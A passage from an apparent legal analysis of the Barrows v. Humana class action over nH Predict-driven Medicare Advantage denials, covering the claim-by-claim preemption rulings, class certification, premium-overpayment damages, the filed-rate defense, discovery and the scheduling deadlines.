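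The passages the plaintiffs quote from Humana's documents are vaguer. Humana states that it "works with your doctors and other providers" to help members get appropriate care, does not reward anyone for denying coverage and will explain a refusal in writing. None of these passages specifies who makes coverage decisions. Jennings wrote that the contract promised individual assessment by medical professionals, but she did not quote a term containing that promise.

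The plaintiffs have since said, in the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan*, that Humana's contracts allow only physicians to decide medical necessity. A clear term saying so would make the contract claim much stronger. But if Humana promised only to follow Medicare's rules, a court would have to apply those rules to decide the claim, and Humana could raise its preemption argument again.

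### Unjust enrichment and fraud

Jennings allowed the unjust enrichment claim to proceed and Tunheim did not, probably because the Humana plaintiffs had redrafted theirs. The *Lokken* plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth had kept "medical payments owed" to them. Tunheim held that federal law preempted that claim because a court would need Medicare's coverage rules to work out what the payments should have been. The Humana plaintiffs had used the same phrase in 2023 but removed it in 2024. Jennings could therefore treat their claim as one about premiums, which a court could decide from the Evidence of Coverage.

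Near the end of her opinion, Jennings writes that the unjust enrichment claim "is preempted". This is almost certainly a drafting error, because her reasoning two pages earlier reaches the opposite conclusion, her order lets the claim proceed, and both sides have since treated it as part of the case. The claim has a different weakness. The plaintiffs plead it as an alternative in case the contract turns out to be void or unenforceable, but Jennings let it proceed on the ground that it requires only an interpretation of the contract.

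The fraud claim is weaker. The plaintiffs allege that Humana should have told them, before they enrolled or renewed, that an algorithm would decide their coverage. Humana replied that any duty to disclose this would come from the Medicare Act. Jennings held that a court would only have to examine whether Humana had misled members in its own contract. She also relied on *Hofler v. Aetna* (2002), in which the Ninth Circuit held that Medicare "does not completely preempt state tort law claims".

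*Hofler* is poor support for this. The court decided it a year before Congress widened the preemption clause. It also addressed a different question, complete preemption, which determines whether a state claim becomes a federal one. A claim that remains a state claim can still fail because of an ordinary preemption defense.

After the amendment, the Ninth Circuit held in *Uhm* that federal law preempted a fraud claim against Humana over marketing that CMS regulates. Jennings considered *Uhm* but found *Lokken* more persuasive. But the *Lokken* plaintiffs had not alleged common-law fraud, so Tunheim did not rule on such a claim. None of these decisions binds a court in Kentucky, though *Uhm* is the closest to the fraud claim in *Barrows*.

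### What happened to each claim

Jennings held a hearing on preemption on 16 April 2025. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs conceded at the hearing that federal law preempted three of their eight claims. Jennings dismissed those three and the North Carolina competition claim with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file them again.

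| Claim against Humana | Jennings's ruling | Comparable claim in *Lokken* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Breach of contract | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| 2. Breach of the implied duty of good faith | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| 3. Unjust enrichment | Proceeds | Dismissed |
| 4. Unfair claims settlement practices (North Carolina) | Dismissed; plaintiffs conceded | None under North Carolina law |
| 5. Unfair competition (North Carolina) | Dismissed as preempted | Dismissed (California law) |
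| 6. Insurance bad faith (21 states) | Dismissed; plaintiffs conceded | Dismissed |
| 7. Unfair insurance practices (Minnesota) | Dismissed; plaintiffs conceded | Dismissed |
| 8. Common-law fraud | Proceeds | None |

In the joint report of September 2025, Humana preserved three objections to the ruling on the four remaining claims, for an appeal or for later in the case: that federal law preempts the claims, that the plaintiffs did not exhaust their appeals, and that they did not properly present their claims to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Humana had raised the third objection only in a supplementary filing, and Jennings rejected it.

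Humana describes both exhaustion and presentment as limits on the court's jurisdiction, while the plaintiffs reply that only presentment is jurisdictional. A federal court must dismiss a case whenever it finds that it lacks jurisdiction, so if Humana's objections are right, it could lose at trial and still have the case thrown out on appeal.

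## Can the case go forward for a whole class, and where does it stand?

The five plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of everyone who has bought a Medicare Advantage plan from Humana since 12 December 2019, four years before they filed the case. The class would include members who never needed post-acute care. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* puts Humana's Medicare Advantage membership at 5.1 million, but the class could be larger because people join and leave every year. The last brief on whether to certify the class is not due until April 2027.

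The plaintiffs are inconsistent about who is in the class. Their formal definition covers every buyer, but elsewhere they say class members "had their coverage automatically and illegally denied" through the tool, which would be a much smaller group. They reserved the right to change the definition.

### What the plaintiffs must show

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. The plaintiffs must show that the class is too large for its members to join one ordinary lawsuit, that the members share a common question, and that the named plaintiffs have typical claims and will represent the class fairly. To recover money for the class, they must also show that common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives.

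Predominance is likely to be the hardest test here. A question is common if the same evidence would answer it for everyone. One example is whether naviHealth told its staff to keep Humana members' stays within 1% of the predicted days. Whether Barrows still needed daily skilled care on 11 December 2021 is an individual question, because the answer depends on her own medical records. If a trial would consist mostly of individual questions, a court should refuse to certify the class.

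The plaintiffs also want an order making Humana change its process. Rule 23 has no predominance test for a class seeking such an order, but the request is now much weaker. OneHome was due to take over Humana's nursing facility reviews in February 2026, so Humana can argue that there is nothing left to stop. Barrows has died and Balani moved to Original Medicare in January 2024, so neither would benefit from the order.

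### Why the plaintiffs are suing over premiums

The four surviving claims rest largely on the theory that members overpaid. Under that theory, the plan was worth less than members paid because it lacked the individual review that Humana allegedly promised, and each member lost the difference.

This suits a class much better than a claim for unpaid care. Humana knows who its members are and what they paid, so nobody has to read millions of medical files. Patients who lost coverage because of the tool would be much harder to identify. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Minnesota refused in March 2026 to certify a class of patients seeking coverage for HIV prevention. The patients' expert had tried to infer from claims data why doctors had ordered certain tests, and the judge found the method unreliable.

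The disadvantage is that premiums are small compared with the cost of care. The plaintiffs give premiums for three of the five named members.

| Plaintiff | Premium per month | Premium per year | Nursing or rehabilitation bills paid or owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkley | $46.00 | $552.00 | $25,000.00 |
| Kohl | $224.00 | $2,688.00 | $22,806.70 |
| Balani (before December 2023) | $137.40 | $1,648.80 | $8,724.00 |

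Merkley would need a refund of about 45 years of premiums to cover her bills. She is unlikely to get a full refund for even one year, because her plan also covered hospitals and doctors. If a jury decided that the missing review made the plan worth 10% less, she would receive about $55 for each year of membership.

A $55 claim is too small to justify hiring a lawyer individually, which is a good argument for a class action. If a million members paid the same premium, their claims would total $55 million a year. But a $55 refund would do little for patients with large unpaid bills. Humana could argue that plaintiffs seeking small refunds for everyone do not adequately represent those patients, especially if a class judgment prevented the patients from suing again over the same conduct. They could opt out of a class seeking money, but they would then have to pursue their own claims and probably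 finish their Medicare appeals first.

The plaintiffs also need a credible way to calculate the percentage, whether it is 10% or another figure. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court required a class's damages model to measure only the harm that the plaintiffs' legal theory covers. An expert might survey older people about how much less they would pay for a plan that used software this way. Their answers would depend heavily on how the survey described nH Predict, and the two sides disagree about what the software did.

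### What did a member with no premium lose?

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in *Lokken*, points out that many Medicare Advantage members pay their plan no premium. A Humana member who paid none has no premium to recover. The plaintiffs also ask for nominal damages, a token sum for a broken promise. But the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court, and a broken promise that cost a member no money may not qualify.

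Less visibly, she may also have lost some extra benefits. Each year a plan sends CMS a bid, its projected monthly cost per member, and CMS compares it with a benchmark for the area. If the bid is higher than the benchmark, members generally pay the difference as a premium. If it is lower, the plan returns part of the difference to the government and spends the rest on extra benefits. Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the plan bids $950, although it expects to spend only $930 because it plans to end nursing stays early. An accurate bid would have left $70 instead of $50 to split between the government and extra benefits, and the member might have had better dental coverage.

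The *Lokken* plaintiffs have a theory that could support a claim like this. According to UnitedHealth Group, the plaintiffs said in April 2026 that the company's bids had overstated how much care members would use, which led CMS to approve rates that were too high. They had asked for every bid since 2017.

The same mechanism could help Humana. If its bids reflected the savings from shorter stays, members received some of those savings through lower premiums or extra benefits. A healthy member who never needed a nursing facility might then have benefited overall.

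### Humana's objections to a class

In the parties' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan*, Humana objects that the court would have to examine each person's medical records and nH Predict outputs to find out who was harmed, that naviHealth never used the tool for many members of the proposed class, and that no method could calculate damages for everyone. Humana also maintains that physicians made every denial. That argument is about who should win, and it may help the plaintiffs get a class, because it raises a question common to the class if Humana can prove it with evidence about naviHealth's general practice.

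The objection about individual records would probably defeat a class of patients seeking payment for care. It is much weaker against the overpayment theory, because a member's loss would not depend on her health. The plaintiffs can similarly argue that members overpaid even if naviHealth never used the tool on them, just as someone who buys a broken smoke alarm has overpaid even if her house never catches fire.

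That answer does not work for every member because, by Humana's account, naviHealth did not review care everywhere. A member in an area it never covered may have received the review she paid for. The plaintiffs could deal with this by limiting the class to the areas and years in which naviHealth reviewed care, and Humana's records should make that possible. The complaint's class definition has no such limit and looks too broad.

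The contract claim is the best candidate for class certification. The plaintiffs allege that every member's contract contained the same passages about coverage decisions. If so, a court can decide what Humana promised in one ruling for all members. The passages are vague, which seriously weakens the claim, but that problem would apply equally to every member.

Fraud is harder to try as a class. The plaintiffs allege that members would not have enrolled, or would have paid less, if they had known about the tool. Humana replies that each member would have to prove that the failure to disclose it mattered to her. A member who chose Humana because her cardiologist was in its network may not have cared how it reviewed nursing stays. The plaintiffs could argue that the omission would have mattered to any reasonable buyer, but states differ on whether that is enough. State laws on unjust enrichment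 also vary, and the plaintiffs propose separate classes for their five home states as a fallback on that claim.

The plaintiffs have not yet had to answer Humana in detail. Their argument so far is mainly the complaint's list of questions common to the class, such as whether Humana had a practice of relying on nH Predict instead of assessing patients individually.

### The filed-rate defense

The filed-rate doctrine could also block the overpayment theory. It bars customers from recovering damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. UnitedHealth Group asked to add this defense in *Lokken* on 10 August 2026, arguing that CMS approves Medicare Advantage bids and premiums and that a court may not question them.

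Merkley's premium shows how the defense would work in Humana's case. If she paid $552 a year and a jury gave her back $55, she would in effect have paid $497 for a plan that CMS had approved at $552. UnitedHealth Group adds that a "filed rate" includes the service as well as the price, which would make it harder for plaintiffs to argue that their complaint is only about the service.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the *Lokken* plaintiffs respond that they accept the approved price and are suing because they did not get what they paid for. They cite *Harvey v. Centene* (2018), in which a federal court in Washington state let members seek damages for coverage they allegedly never received, on the assumption that their premiums were reasonable. They also cite *Taqueria El Primo* (2023), in which the Minnesota court held that the doctrine did not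 protect an insurance practice the insurer had not disclosed to its regulator. Judge Tunheim, who is hearing *Lokken*, also presided over *Taqueria El Primo*.

This answer is reasonable for the simple version of the theory, provided that CMS did not know how the insurer used nH Predict when it approved the plans. It is much less convincing for the claim about inflated bids. To calculate those damages, a court would have to decide what CMS would have approved if the bids had been accurate, and the doctrine forbids that kind of calculation. Members who paid no premium may therefore depend on the version of the theory most vulnerable to the defense.

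Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted UnitedHealth's request to add the defense after a 41-minute hearing on 1 September and issued no written opinion, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of that date. The plaintiffs had objected mainly that the company had waited too long. The defense is now number 23 in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), but no court has ruled on whether it defeats the claims.

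Humana may also be raising the filed-rate defense. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) of 17 July notes that the Barrows plaintiffs have agreed to let Humana add "an additional affirmative defense" to its answer, but does not name it. The filed-rate doctrine is the most likely candidate, though the evidence is circumstantial and only Humana's amended answer would confirm it. Some of the same law firms represent the plaintiffs in Barrows and *Lokken*. On 24 March 2026, the Barrows plaintiffs sent Humana their second set of document requests, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026) of April, and the *Lokken* plaintiffs asked UnitedHealth for its CMS bids. UnitedHealth then sought the *Lokken* plaintiffs' consent to the filed-rate defense as part of a deal over those documents. The Barrows plaintiffs gave Humana their consent in negotiations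 that also settled what it would produce in response to the March requests.

### Discovery

Humana had produced documents in fourteen batches by 1 July 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026) of that month. Humana said the last batch completed its production of emails for the plaintiffs' first set of requests and substantially completed it for the second.

The plaintiffs have had more trouble with naviHealth, which presumably holds the best evidence about how its staff used the tool. Because naviHealth is not a defendant, they had to subpoena it, and it objected in April. In May their lawyer told the magistrate judge that they might have to ask a federal court in Tennessee, where naviHealth has its headquarters, to enforce the subpoena. The *Order* (2026) of 20 May from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky records this as one reason they wanted more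 time.

The plaintiffs in *Lokken*, where naviHealth is a defendant, have had more success. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered broad disclosure about UnitedHealth's claims process (law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the records after saying that some went back nearly nine years (InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). Lawyers who work on both cases may have seen these documents, but they may not be able to use them against Humana, because courts often restrict confidential material to the case in which a party produced it.

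Humana has served ten subpoenas of its own, seven on the plaintiffs' relatives or representatives and three on former naviHealth employees. Many of the relatives and representatives helped with the insurance claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers represent all ten people. The former employees could be important witnesses, because they may know whether naviHealth applied the 1% target to Humana's members. Humana has said that shortly after the plaintiffs file their class motion, it will question the named plaintiffs and some of their relatives under oath, and may also question the former employees.

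### The schedule and the latest filing

The *Scheduling Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky made the class motion due in June 2026. In July the court granted both sides' request for another sixteen weeks. Magistrate Judge Colin Lindsay, who manages the schedule, will now extend a deadline only for reasons beyond the lawyers' control.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
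| Plaintiffs' class motion and expert reports | 15 October 2026 |
| End of discovery on the named plaintiffs and the class | 10 December 2026 |
| Humana's response and expert reports | 13 January 2027 |
| Depositions of Humana's experts | 12 March 2027 |
| Plaintiffs' reply | 13 April 2027 |

As of 5 December 2026, the latest filing found in the case is the order of 17 July, so it is unclear whether the plaintiffs filed their class motion by 15 October, obtained another extension or settled. In September 2025, neither side expected a prompt settlement, but they planned to reconsider settling around the time of the class motion.

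Judge Jennings has no deadline for ruling on the class. She ruled on dismissal almost 17 months after Humana first asked for it, so this decision could take until 2028. Whichever side loses can then ask the Sixth Circuit for permission to appeal immediately. That court considered such a request in December 2025 in *In re Humana*, an unrelated case about phone calls, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

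*Lokken* is on a similar timetable. As of August 2026, the plaintiffs' class motion was due on 31 December, and the *Scheduling Order* of 21 May (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) called for the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed since, because Elkins asked both sides in September to propose extensions. If Tunheim rules first, Jennings will not have to follow him, but she relied on his reasoning for much of her preemption ruling.
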